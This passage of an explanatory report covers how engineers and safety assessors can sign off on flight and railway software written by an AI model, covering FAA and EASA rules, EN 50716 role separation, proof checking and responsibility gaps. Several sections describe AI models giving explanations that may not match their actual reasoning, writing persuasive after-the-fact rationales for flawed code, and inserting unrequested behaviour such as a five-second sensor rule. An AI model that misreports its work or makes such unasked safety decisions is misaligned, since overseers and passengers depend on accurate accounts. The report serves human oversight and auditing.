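There are reasons to let a model do some of the reading. The handbook already lets a DER rely on other people's reading while remaining accountable for the result, and she would still be accountable if one of the readers were a model. A model also doesn't get tired partway through a long program. The FAA thinks a single AI might one day review all the material on an aircraft and find gaps in the compliance reports, though it considers this a longer-term research topic.

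Still, the provision is about engineers, and the agency insists on treating AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human", because it thinks that describing AI as a person blurs who is responsible. On that view, an AI reviewer is a tool, which the DER may use but can't count as one of the experienced engineers whose evaluation she relies on. Also, if an engineer tells her that a function is safe, she can ask how he knows, and she has probably seen enough of his work to judge the answer. A model will produce an explanation too, but the explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached its verdict.

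She can reasonably use the model to look for problems. If it reports that the code ignores a failed sensor, she can open the file and check, so a false alarm takes only a few minutes of her time. A report that it found nothing wrong gives her nothing to check, so she should treat it as very weak evidence at best, and certainly not as a substitute for someone's review.

### Telling the FAA before the work starts

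Under the handbook, an applicant that wants to use new or unproven technology must first work out with the FAA whether a DER should make the finding. A DER must also consult the FAA when she has questions about how a regulation applies to new or unconventional processes.

A new way of producing software can lead the FAA to involve itself more closely, even when the finished program, like the door controller, is ordinary code on an ordinary processor. Under its software guidelines, the agency decides how closely to involve itself by looking at, among other things, the software's level, any "novel software methods", and the experience of both the applicant and the available designees. Few designees can have much experience with AI-written flight software. For the first such programs, at least at the higher levels, the FAA may well have its own engineers make the finding rather than a designee.

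In its roadmap, the FAA planned to tell applicants to disclose any use of AI in their systems "or in the development of documents", and to discuss a path to certification early. The agency scheduled a draft of this policy for the end of 2024, but it is unclear whether the FAA issued one. The FAA also expected to be directly involved in AI projects because they are novel or unusual.

Without a firm disclosure rule, a DER may not know that AI wrote the code she is reviewing, since nothing in a source file reliably shows who wrote it. The best time to ask is when the company submits its plan for the software aspects of certification, which describes its methods and tools. If the plan doesn't mention AI, she can ask the company to state in writing whether it will use AI and for what. She can then hold the company to that statement when it delivers the code.

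A DER who has full authority but doubts that she should use it must discuss her concern with the FAA before handing over the finding. If the agency agrees to make the finding, she sends it the data with a written explanation instead of a Form 8110-3. The FAA may instead decide that she should make the finding herself. She could still decline to approve the data, though a consultant who does that often may have trouble finding clients.

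### Signing without federal protection

If the door opens in flight and passengers sue, the DER can't rely on the government to defend her. The FAA advises company DERs to ask their employers about indemnification, which is a promise to cover an employee's legal costs and damages. A consultant has no employer to ask, so she would need insurance or a similar promise from the client.

AI makes this exposure harder to judge. The FAA expects DERs to follow "good practice", which it describes as the product of experience and know-how built up over years, and it can end the appointment of a DER who keeps departing from it. A DER who approves an ordinary hydraulic pump can show that she did what careful DERs have done for decades, but AI-written door controllers have no such history. If no good practice exists yet for them, a DER who approves one can't prove that she followed it, and her opponents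 can't easily prove that she departed from it. A court would have to decide what a careful person in her position should have done, probably with the help of expert witnesses who disagree.

The handbook gives her some protection against being rushed. Nobody may pressure a DER to approve data that she hasn't had enough time to review, and she must report anyone who tries. The FAA wrote this rule before a company could produce 170,000 lines over a weekend, but it fits that case well. Such pressure has been a problem among engineers who hold delegated authority inside manufacturers, and the FAA's *N 8100.19* extends procedures to stop their employers from interfering with them.

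### The precedent of code generated from models

For years, designees have approved flight code that no person typed. In model-based development, an engineer draws the controller as a diagram of connected blocks, called a model (not an AI model). For the cabin door, one block might subtract the outside pressure from the cabin pressure, a second compare the difference with a limit, and a third hold the lock closed if the difference is too high. A program called a code generator then translates the diagram into source code. RTCA published DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, for model-based development, and the FAA applies its own software guidelines to this kind of development.

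A DER can accept generated code if the company's engineers have either verified it as they would a colleague's code or qualified the generator. Qualifying a tool under DO-330, a companion standard, means showing that it is dependable enough for engineers to skip some of that verification. The DER can then sign even if no one has read large parts of the code.

This case is a weaker precedent for AI-written code than it looks, though companies will surely cite it, because it depends on two conditions that AI authorship removes. First, a person made the design decisions when drawing the diagram, so the DER could ask why the limit had one value and not another. When a model works from 300 lines of specification, it makes many of those decisions itself. Second, the generator translated each kind of block by set rules, so the same diagram always produced the same code, and the company could keep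 the exact version it had qualified. A language model can produce different programs from the same prompt, and its supplier may replace it between releases of the controller.

Qualification is the hardest of these to replace. To show that a tool works correctly, a company needs to define correct output. That's simple for a block that compares two numbers, but much harder for a sentence such as "the door must stay locked when opening it would be dangerous", which a model could turn into thousands of different programs, only some of them safe. Freezing the model and removing all randomness would make its output repeatable, but it could still make the same mistake every time.

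Companies could still rely on part of the precedent by having an AI model draw the diagram and a qualified generator translate it into code. Engineers would still have to review the design as if a stranger had proposed it, but a few dozen pages of diagrams are much easier to read than 20,000 lines of code.

A company could instead, in principle, qualify the proof checker, which is a fixed program with an exactly defined job, like the old code generator that earlier DERs trusted to write code. RTCA also has a supplement for mathematical proof, DO-333. If the DER accepts the checker, it matters much less that nobody can qualify the model that wrote the code, at least for the properties the proof covers.

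### AI as a development tool in FAA and EASA policy

Most of what the aviation authorities have published on AI concerns systems that carry a trained model on board, such as a neural network that recognises a runway. The FAA sees a basic difficulty with these systems, because engineers can't trace thousands of learned numerical weights back to requirements. An AI model wrote the cabin door controller, but the controller is ordinary code that doesn't change in service, and engineers can trace its lines to requirements if they put in the time. However, the FAA's usual methods also assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design, and the controller may not have one.

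The FAA has said less about AI as a development tool. Its main position is that companies are responsible for their products and for showing compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". It says that an AI model "is not accountable for anything" and that the people who design and maintain the system are accountable unless the law says otherwise. The agency made the use of language models to write software, test it and trace requirements a high research priority, reasoning that people also make mistakes in these tasks and that a model might do them with more assurance. It also warned that models can invent material or miss some of the criteria. These statements don't specify what evidence a DER should ask for.

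In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposed that regulators decide case by case, according to risk, whether a company must qualify an AI tool. Tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified may not require qualification". A company that relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Companies that use code generators have long had a similar choice between checking the output and qualifying the tool.

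The paper is a contribution to discussion and binds nobody, including American DERs. EASA's more formal work is still in progress. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of its guidance in June 2026. The paper doesn't explain what would count as full or independent verification. But EASA says in its discussion of human oversight that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", so a company would be unwise to assume that an engineer's quick look counts as either.

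In the cabin door example, the proof checker, which is independent of the model, has verified that the code meets the specification in every case the specification covers. For that part, the company has a good argument that it needn't qualify the model. The argument would be weak if the company relied on tests the same model wrote, because the model could misread a requirement the same way in both the code and the tests.

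The checker has not verified any behaviour that the specification leaves out, such as what the code does when a pressure sensor fails. Under EASA's approach, the company would have to qualify the model, which isn't practical, or have someone independent verify that behaviour. The DER should spend most of her week of reading on such cases, and read only a few functions chosen at random.

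## Assessing safety independently when the author is a machine

A DER decides whether particular data meet particular regulations, whereas an independent safety assessor (ISA) judges a whole system and how its developers worked. On European railways, the rules for assessing software are in EN 50716, a standard from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards. It covers onboard software as well as signalling, so it applies to the train door controller. National standards bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw older standards that conflict with it.

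CENELEC's standard *Railway Applications* (2023) assigns software one of five levels according to the risk if it fails. The lowest, Basic Integrity, needs no assessor. For the other four, safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, the supplier or the customer must appoint one. The assessor may see all the project's documents, watch tests and ask for more checks. She evaluates the staff's competence, choice of methods, test evidence and control of changes. Her report lists every departure from the standard, with her judgement of how much each matters, and ends with a conclusion and recommendations.

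The assessor doesn't release the software; release requires the agreement of the validator, who works on the project. To form her opinion, the assessor needs "a system understanding of the software" in its intended environment. CENELEC doesn't ask her to read every line, but it does require the source code to be readable and understandable.

### The assessment body in EU law

EU Regulation 402/2013 created a similar role that people often confuse with the ISA. A company that plans a significant change to the railway must appoint an assessment body to judge whether the company has managed the risks of the change correctly and whether the results are good enough for the system to meet its safety requirements. An ISA's job comes mostly from standards and contracts. According to *Working method of the Assessment Body*, guidance that the EU's railway agency (ERA) coordinated in 2019, EU railway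 law mentions ISAs only in the rules for signalling.

Some companies had concluded that the assessment body only needed to check that they had gone through each step, and that an ISA would do any deeper technical work. ERA rejected this. The assessment body must examine the most dangerous risks thoroughly, however the company ranks them, though it may sample the rest. The two roles therefore overlap in practice, and one firm may well do both.

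EU railway safety law generally doesn't cover metros, so the metro operator in the door example would appoint an ISA because of EN 50716 or its contract. The assessor can still use ERA's methods.

### Who must be separate from whom

CENELEC gives two reasons for separating roles. People in different roles are less likely to share a misconception or make the same mistake, and people who judge safety should be free of pressure from colleagues, managers and commercial interests.

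| Role | Task | Required separation |
|---|---|---|
| Designer and implementer | Turn the requirements into a design and code | At SIL 1 to 4, they can't be the testers of their own component |
| Verifier | Checks the output of each phase of development | Can't be the requirements manager, designer or implementer |
| Validator | Agrees or refuses to release the software | Can't be the requirements manager, designer, implementer or project manager; at SIL 3 and 4, can't report to the project manager |
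| Assessor | Judges the development process and the software's fitness for use | Must be outside the project team and organisationally independent of it |

Only a person, a group or an organisation can hold one of these roles, and the company must record the names of the staff it assigns to them, so a model can't be the implementer. Even if a model writes the door controller, the company must name a human implementer who is competent in the programming language, and the assessor can ask that person to demonstrate this competence.

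The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, grades independence more finely, from I0 to I3. At I1, someone other than the author must do the check. At I2, the checker must also report to a different direct manager, and at I3 the checker must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product. The final safety assessment requires I3 for the most critical class of function and I2 for the class below it. Even at I3 the assessor may work for the carmaker, and EN 50716 likewise allows an assessor from the supplier's own organisation. Both standards deal with people and reporting lines, so it isn't clear how to apply either to two copies of a language model.

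### AI in the train and AI in the toolbox

CENELEC already restricts AI in EN 50716, whose table of software architecture techniques marks AI and machine learning as "not recommended" at SIL 1 to 4. A company may still use such a technique if it documents its reasons. Critical Software, which develops railway software, therefore overstates the restriction in *AI in Railway Software* when it writes that the table "prohibits" AI.

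The restriction applies to software that learned its behaviour from data and runs on the train, because engineers can't tell how much of that behaviour their tests have covered. The door controller is ordinary code, so the restriction doesn't apply to it.

In April 2026 the committee circulated a draft amendment, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), which would add guidance on AI tools, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements. Under the draft wording reproduced in the reseller iTeh's entry for the amendment, the table would not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code. This would make clear that a company may use a model to write the door controller without having to justify a technique that is "not recommended".

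The draft isn't in force, and publication is planned for April 2027. CENELEC's members had until 26 June to respond. Voting at the Serbian standards institute (ISS) closed on 5 June, according to its entry for the draft, *Railway Applications*. An assessor can already use the guidance but can't fail a project merely for ignoring it.

According to iTeh's summary, the guidance on AI tools covers validation of their output, independence of roles, competence of the people involved and integrity of documents. Since the requirements stay the same, the current standard largely determines what this means for a project. A tool that writes code belongs in the strictest of three classes, because its mistakes can end up in the program. The company needs evidence that the output is correct or that the company would detect any errors. It could offer a record of successful use, but it must justify each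 new version of a tool, and a model's supplier can hardly list what changed inside the model after retraining, so checking the output is the realistic option. The proof checker belongs in the middle class, since it can miss a defect but can't put one into the code.

The draft is most specific about reproducibility. Under it, companies should record the versions of any changing models, data and outside services that a tool relies on. They should also consider how to repeat the work if the supplier withdraws the tool, for example by keeping a local copy. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't keep a copy, so it can't have the same model write the controller again after the supplier withdraws it. But it can keep the source code, the proof, the compiler and the proof checker, and use them to rebuild the controller and recheck the proof decades later.

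### Without a developer to question

Assessors normally gather evidence through interviews, as well as audits, document reviews and observation. ERA's *Harmonised template for the AsBo safety assessment report* requires an assessment body that inspects only documents to explain why it didn't cross-check them, for instance by interviewing staff.

A developer who explains his code tells the assessor what problem he was solving and which alternatives he rejected. He may also reveal an assumption he didn't know he was making. Lucas Sanchez, a branch director at the assessment company CERTIFER, says in Critical Software's *Railway Certified Doesn't Mean Safe* that recurring safety problems often come from misunderstandings between groups, such as developers and operators, rather than from a single software defect. An assessor can find such misunderstandings by asking both groups the same question.

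When a model wrote the code, the safety assessor can still interview the people who wrote the specification, instructed the model and accepted its output. But they can't explain a choice the model made if they didn't notice it. Suppose she asks the named implementer why the door controller keeps using an old speed reading for five seconds after the sensor stops reporting. If he first hears of the rule from her, she knows that nobody on the project decided it.

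A written design rationale can replace some of what an independent assessor loses when the author is a machine. For each important decision, it records the alternatives, the reason for the choice and the person who accepted it. The assessor should check when the team wrote it, because a model can produce a convincing rationale for finished code, including its mistakes. The rationale is much better evidence if it was written before the code and the person named for each decision can defend it without notes.

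She can also ask the company to run the model again. If ten fresh runs from the same specification handle a silent sensor in four different ways, the specification leaves the matter open and a person has to decide it. Agreement between the runs is weaker evidence. If the model would do something different in one run out of five, there is still an 11% chance that all ten runs do the same thing. The runs can also agree because the model makes the same bad choice every time.

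An assessor can trace hazards without relying on anyone's explanation. ERA recommends a "vertical slice", in which the assessor follows one serious risk through every step of the company's work. For the doors, she would start with the hazard that they open while the train is moving and trace it to the code and tests, much as a DER traces a requirement. She should also work backwards from every line that can switch the door release on. Under EN 50716, if the team can't adequately trace a piece of code to a requirement, it has to show that the code doesn't affect safety. This rule suits AI-written code well because it exposes choices nobody asked for.

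ERA adds that an assessment body needn't tell the company in detail which areas it will examine, so that the company doesn't concentrate its efforts there. This matters more with AI, because a company that knew the areas in advance could have a model produce excellent documents for them overnight.

An independent test is probably the best replacement for an author's answer about how the code behaves. A tester who hasn't seen the code can work from the list of hazards and try situations the specification may have missed, such as an unplugged speed sensor. The result shows what the controller does, regardless of what anyone intended. But the tester has to think of the situation first, and a good interview was one way to find out which situations to try.

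### One model in every role

Suppose the company uses the same model to write the code and to draft the *safety case*, the structured argument that the system is safe enough. The assessor then uses that model to summarise the documents and suggest questions. The organisation chart still satisfies the standard because each role is assigned to a different person.

The separation may still fail to prevent shared mistakes, which is its first purpose. If the model treats "the train has stopped" and "the measured speed is zero" as the same thing, it can make that error in the code, in the safety case and again when it helps the assessor. The documents will then agree. An assessor normally takes such agreement as a good sign, but here it may only reflect their common source.

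Suppose, for illustration, that the author and the reviewer each misread one requirement in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both misread about one requirement in 10,000. If the reviewer is the same model as the author and repeats half of its misreadings, they will both misread about one in 200, which is fifty times as many.

EN 50716 has no rule on the independence of models, but its rules on tools are a starting point. A company can justify a code-writing tool by checking its output with a diverse second tool, meaning one that works on different principles. A new session of the same model doesn't meet that description. A model from another supplier is better, though it may have learned from much of the same text. A proof checker or a test rig works in an entirely different way, so it is the safest choice for anything it can check.

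Critical Software proposes configuring tools to enforce the independence of roles. This could keep the author's notes away from a reviewing model, but it wouldn't remove habits shared by two copies of the same model. Designers are not allowed to manage a validator, but they would regain some of that influence if they wrote the instructions for the model she relies on. The validator and the assessor should each choose and instruct their own tools.

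An assessor who uses AI should also disclose it. ERA's template requires an assessment body to identify any results that come from a subcontractor. A model isn't a subcontractor, but readers have the same reason to want to know which parts of the judgement came from it. The assessor should list the main hazards herself before she reads the model's summary, or she may never notice what it left out.

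Sanchez's main worry about AI in railway safety is overconfidence in its output combined with "a loss of visibility into how decisions are made". He compares it to drivers who follow a navigation system down a closed road. He thinks people must understand AI, supervise it and be ready to override it. He expects the ISA to have the same mission in ten years, but to rely less on static documents and more on safety arguments that teams keep updating with data. This is one assessor's opinion about AI in general, not about code written by AI, and it comes from an undated interview on the site of a company that sells railway software.

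*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), a paper on language models in safety-critical engineering, warns against over-reliance but also against unwarranted rejection. An assessor who failed a door controller just because a model wrote it would be making the second mistake. To fail it, she needs to find something wrong with the controller or with the evidence for it.

### Assessing the train door

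In a hypothetical case, a metro operator appoints an independent safety assessor, and its risk analysis puts the door release at SIL 3. The assessor reads the 300-line specification and the list of hazards, and asks drivers and maintenance staff how the doors behave in practice. Then she checks who did what. The company has named a designer, an implementer, a tester, a verifier and a validator, and has separated the roles correctly. But the tester generated most of the tests with the same model that wrote the code, so the assessor asks for another set from someone who works without it.

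The assessor can't object to the company using a proof. For components at SIL 3, formal proof together with testing and a measure of test coverage is an approved combination. An assessor has to accept approved combinations and check only that the team applied them correctly. She also can't let the company substitute the proof for the tests, since testing is mandatory at this level.

For her vertical slice, she picks the hazard that the doors open while the train is moving. She works backwards from the code that switches the release on and finds the five-second rule. It doesn't trace to any requirement, and the implementer can't explain it. She asks for a test on a simulated train. When the tester disconnects the speed sensor at a platform, lets the train pull away and presses the door button after three seconds, the release switches on.

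That finding, a "blocking" issue in ERA's template, stops her from signing a positive report. The company might offer to tell drivers not to touch the button while the train is moving, and ask her to treat the issue as non-blocking. She should refuse, because the controller is there to protect passengers from that mistake. The fault also points to a gap in the specification, which under EN 50716 should cover how the system behaves when equipment fails, so she asks the company to go through every other sensor failure.

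The company adds the missing requirements and has the model revise the code and the proof. After any change, the team must return to the relevant phase of development and work out what else the change affects. A human programmer would probably have altered a few dozen lines. If the model has rewritten 6,000, many of the assessor's earlier checks may apply to code that no longer exists, and she has to repeat them before signing off on the new version.

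## Deciding how much the signer must understand

An assessor faced with 6,000 rewritten lines can't decide what to recheck until she knows what she needs to understand. The rules require a DER to have "understood" the supporting data, a railway assessor to have a system understanding of the software, and an engineer in North Carolina to have full professional knowledge of her work. None of these rules specifies how deep the understanding must be.

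Part of the difficulty is that understanding a program can mean four different things. For the train door controller, they are:

- What the system does. It switches the door release on if the driver presses the button and the measured speed is zero, and otherwise keeps it off.
- Why the code achieves this. Certain lines set the release signal, and no route through the program reaches them at a measured speed above zero.
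- When it would fail. A wheel may lock on an icy rail, or the speed sensor may go silent while the controller keeps using an old reading for five seconds.
- How people and tools checked it. A proof checker accepted the proof, testers ran the controller on a rig, and each check relied on certain assumptions.

A person can easily have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who program with AI agents, accepted the code and ran the test cases, and said, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation". The participant knew what the program should do and something about how it had been checked, but only partly why it worked, and perhaps very little about when it would fail.

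People disagree about which of the four a signer needs. Some would let her sign only if she could redo the work, others would require only that she understand the evidence well, and a few would hold her accountable even if she understood nothing. Critics of this last view say it produces scapegoats.

### Being able to redo the work

The strictest view is that a signer must be able to reproduce what she signs for, as North Carolina's licensing board requires of engineers who use AI. One argument for this view draws on the computer scientist Peter Naur's idea that programming is "theory building", which Feng, Damevski, Santos and colleagues (2026) recall in *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver*. Naur's idea is that a programmer produces both the code and a mental model of why the system is the way it is. An engineer who could have built the door controller can form such a model, so she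 is more likely to notice code that doesn't belong.

The view also fits an old idea of fairness. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), describes a traditional programmer who writes every statement of a program. Because he can explain how it works and others can check his explanation, it is fair to hold him responsible for its errors.

The ability to redo the work is no protection if the signer doesn't use it. If an engineer never opens the file, she won't know about the five-second rule in this door controller, even if she has built ten others.

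A bigger problem is that human teams hardly ever met this standard either. The chief engineer of an airliner can't personally redo the engine metallurgy, the wiring and the flight software. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) gives an extreme example, a particle physics article with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One of the five groups that analysed the data spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of it. If the others worked at the same rate, the experiment took some 280 person-years, or about seven working lives. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article.

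Hardwig calls this situation *epistemic dependence*. One person has good reasons to believe a claim, and a second person has good reasons to believe that the first one does. The second person's reasons are facts about the first person, such as her training and the care she took, and add no evidence for the claim itself. Hardwig thinks that relying on others like this is rational, and that someone who tried to check everything personally would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. Rolin's *Trust in Science*, which draws on a later Hardwig paper from 1991, gives a practical reason for this reliance: gathering the evidence often takes too long or costs too much for one scientist.

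Hardwig sets out the structure as a chain. Applied to a human team building the door controller, it might look like this:

1. A sensor engineer knows that on a dry rail the sensor never reads zero while the train is moving.
2. A programmer takes this from the sensor engineer, and knows that if it is true, the code keeps the release off while the train moves.
3. A lock engineer knows that the doors can't open while the release is off.
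4. The team leader relies on the programmer and the lock engineer, and concludes that the doors stay closed while the train moves on a dry rail.
5. The chief engineer relies on the team leader and signs.

None of the five has all the evidence. In Hardwig's view, either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the group knows it. In both cases, he argues, a sound chain of appeals to authority has to end with people who have the evidence.

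Defenders of the strict view can reply that although the chief engineer couldn't redo everything, each part had someone in the group who could redo it. This is a good reply, and it also explains what a team loses when a model writes the code. Without a programmer who wrote the code, the team leader is relying on an understanding that no person has. A proof checker can make up for some of this loss, but it can't check how the code handles a silent sensor, because the specification doesn't cover that case.

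It is unreasonable to require one person to be able to redo the whole controller, including 150,000 lines of proof. Most chief engineers would have failed that standard long before AI. But it is reasonable to ask whether each part that matters for safety has somebody on the project who understands it, and a team that uses AI can fail that test without noticing.

### Knowing the specification, the evidence and its limits

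A more moderate view is that the signer must know what the controller should do, how people and tools checked it, and what those checks don't cover, but needn't know why each line works. She would spend her time on questions that a proof checker can't answer, such as whether the specification is right for a metro that runs through icy winters. In the panel discussion that Feng and colleagues analysed, one speaker called engineers "the arbiters of intent", whose job includes deciding whether a generated and often unread program suits its purpose.

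Moral philosophy gives this view some support. Philosophers usually think that a person deserves blame only if she had enough control over what she did and knew enough about it. The second requirement is called the epistemic condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may have to be aware of, which for the door engineer would be:

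- her action: she is letting the controller into service
- its moral significance: passengers could be hurt
- its possible consequences: the doors might open while the train is moving
- the alternatives: she could refuse to sign

She can be aware of all four without having followed 20,000 lines of code.

Philosophers disagree about how specifically the signer must have foreseen the consequences to be blamed for them. Some think she must have believed that this particular kind of event might happen. Others think a more general belief is enough, such as that somebody might get hurt. On the second view, an engineer who knew that an overlooked sensor fault could open the doors may be to blame for an accident caused by the five-second rule, even if she had never heard of the rule.

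Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons have proposed a similar standard, the *tracing condition*. It requires that at least one person who designs or uses a system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The condition requires understanding the system's abilities and limits, which is much less than being able to rebuild it.

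The requirement that one person have both kinds of awareness is important. Suppose the programmer who prompted the model knows it handles sensor faults badly, but assumes the signer will catch any problems. The signer knows she will have to answer for the controller, but thinks the model is excellent. Between them they have both kinds of awareness, but the controller may still go into service with a fault that either could have prevented.

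Some experienced programmers already work in roughly this way. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examines what four practitioners have written about working with AI, and all four hold that the human is responsible for the outcome. Willison calls it a dereliction of duty to deliver code without proof that it works, presumably meaning evidence rather than a formal proof. Hashimoto wants a thorough manual review before anyone ships AI-written code. But the quotations also include the admission "These days I don't read much code anymore". Four people's habits with ordinary software don't establish what is good enough for a train door, but they show that people can feel fully responsible for code they haven't read.

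Even under the moderate view, a signer can know the specification and the evidence very well and still not know when the controller would fail, because the five-second rule appears in neither. Feng and colleagues' panellists had a similar worry about teaching. They thought students who work only at a high level, without knowing what lies underneath, will struggle when generated software breaks. The paper leaves open how much grounding a person needs to supervise code she didn't write.

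A defender of the moderate view can reasonably answer that the signer must also know the limits of the evidence. An engineer who understands that the proof covers only what the specification mentions will ask what the controller does in every other case, and will read the code to find out. This needn't take long. If only 600 of the 20,000 lines can affect the door release, she can read them in ten hours at a line a minute, though she would also need good evidence that the other 19,400 lines can't affect it.

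The answer changes the view, since she now has to understand why some of the code works. But she needs that understanding only where a mistake could open the doors, and a competent engineer can acquire it in days instead of months.

### Accountability without understanding

Some people think accountability shouldn't depend on understanding at all. They see it as a practical way to give someone a strong reason to take care and to give victims someone to pursue. Neither purpose depends on what the signer understood. A shop owner can be held liable for a defective kettle without knowing how a thermostat works.

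*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to firms. It recommends strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, so that a company can't avoid liability by blaming an AI agent's autonomous reasoning. It would also place all responsibility on the people who configure the agent. The argument is fairly convincing for companies, because they can choose their tools, buy insurance and spread the cost over many customers. It is less convincing for an individual signer, who often can't do any of these things.

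A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a bad signature would cost the engineer *L* = $500,000 in penalties and lost income, and there is a 1% chance that the controller has a fault that will lead to this. An extra check would cost her *c* = $2,000 of her time. If she understands the controller well enough for the check to catch half of such faults, it lowers the chance from *p*₀ = 1% to *p*₁ = 0.5%. The check is worth doing if

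(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *c*

Here the left side is 0.005 × $500,000 = $2,500, so she does the check. If she can't understand what the check finds, *p*₁ equals *p*₀ and the left side is zero, even if the penalty rises to $5 million. The penalty then affects only whether she signs and what she charges, which makes her a kind of poorly funded insurer.

Accountability involves more than bearing the consequences. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which a person has to explain and justify her conduct to a forum. The forum may question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences. A licensing board is one such forum. It can take away the licence of an engineer who understands nothing about the controller, but she can't give it an explanation, so the board would learn little that could help prevent the next accident.

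Supporters of this view reply that accountability leads to understanding, because the threat of punishment gives the signer a reason to learn what she is signing. She can study the controller, demand better evidence, hire a specialist or refuse to sign.

Moral philosophers have reached a similar conclusion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre, thinking it is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she breaks an arm. His ignorance seems to excuse him. But if he had thrown away the operating booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that his ignorance was his own fault and so doesn't fully excuse him. An engineer who signs without reading the list of assumptions behind a proof is in much the same position.

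A few philosophers argue that ignorance excuses people unless it results from something they did knowing it was wrong. Most reject this view because it would excuse too many wrongdoers. FitzPatrick, one of the critics, instead judges people by what they could reasonably have been expected to find out, given their abilities and opportunities. By that test, an engineer who had six weeks with the controller has no excuse for missing the five-second rule, but one whose employer gave her two days might.

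But the second engineer still signed. Another philosopher, Guerrero, argues that a person can be to blame for acting while unsure whether the act is permissible, even if the uncertainty isn't her fault. If the engineer knew that two days weren't enough, she can be blamed for signing code she knew she hadn't examined, though not for failing to find the rule.

Holding a signer accountable can work even if she doesn't understand the code or proof at first, provided she has the time, access and skill to come to understand it, or a real choice to refuse to sign. If she can neither understand it nor refuse, punishing her serves little purpose.

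### The signer as scapegoat

Critics worry about that last case. Matthias argues that a person can be responsible for a machine only if she has enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. He thinks people lose this control when machines learn while they operate. His examples include a lift that learns new traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and the machine can't be blamed, so nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias calls this a *responsibility gap*.

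The door controller doesn't fit this description well, because it doesn't learn in service and an engineer can inspect and correct it. Matthias uses such programs as his example of clear responsibility, but he assumes that a person wrote them. He says that genetic programming, an older technique in which a computer evolves programs by trial and error, puts a layer of machine-generated code between the programmer and the product. An AI model that writes the door controller does the same. The signer could in principle inspect every line, but she may not have eight weeks to do it.

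Matthias considers something close to a sign-off, in which a human expert verifies the machine's output and takes responsibility for it, but dismisses it in a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer. He argues that the machine is meant for places without an expert, and that nobody would need it if every machine could have one. This objection is weaker for software. Reading 20,000 lines takes much less time than writing them, and a proof checker can verify a proof that no one would want to read. A company can therefore gain a lot from AI while still paying an expert to examine the result, and loses most of the benefit only if the expert has to understand everything.

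More recently, *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) applies the idea to generative AI. It distinguishes gaps in users' knowledge of how an output was produced from gaps in their power to influence it. It also cites a list of four responsibility gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. A signature lets a regulator know whom to question, which is a start on public accountability, but it doesn't make the signer culpable for a fault she couldn't have found.

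People may blame the signer even for a failure she had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied how people assign blame after accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish says this is more than ordinary scapegoating, because the way the system divides control helps produce it.

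One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. But the operators made this serious mistake because the plant's designers had given them the wrong information.

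A signer can be misled in much the same way. The message that a proof checker has accepted the proof is true, like the reading from the full tank. But the proof is about the train's measured speed, and the signer may think it is about its actual speed.

Elish found a similar pattern after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off while the car drove itself. The police chief nonetheless suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators also questioned whether the driver had been watching the road.

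The pattern has exceptions. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the operators couldn't have known about the malfunction, and that the accidents became public only after months of investigation. By contrast, a train door that opened between stations would make the news within the hour. The driver who pressed the button would probably be blamed first, and the engineer whose name is on the safety statement might well be next.

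There is evidence that AI coding tools create the conditions for this. *Looks Fine to Me* concludes that people may keep formal responsibility for code without developing the understanding needed to exercise it. *Where Accountability Lives* reports finding the structure of a moral crumple zone in the documentation of software projects that use AI agents.

Still, a signer has more time and more options than a reactor operator. The operators at Three Mile Island had to act at four in the morning while alarms were going off. An engineer who signs for a door controller has weeks to think, can ask for more evidence, and has the right to refuse. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) argues that assigning responsibility requires a relevant contribution, a duty that applied to the person, and evidence that connects the two. A signature is itself a contribution, and professional rules attach duties to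 it, so the engineer can fairly be held accountable for signing carelessly even if she had no part in writing the code.

The strength of this defence depends on whether she can actually refuse. If her employer would replace her with somebody more willing, or gives her an afternoon for work that needs a month, she has about as much control as the reactor operators had. Writers on the tracing condition suggest a way to divide responsibility in such cases. A pilot should find out before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let him do his duty, and the people who design those systems must make it possible for him to find out. If he did what he could and they didn't, the responsibility traces back to them. Similarly, an engineer should ask before she accepts the job whether she will get the time and access she needs, and the company must provide both. She should answer for the decision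 to sign and for faults that a careful person could have found with the time and access she had, and the company should answer for the rest.

### Explanations from the model

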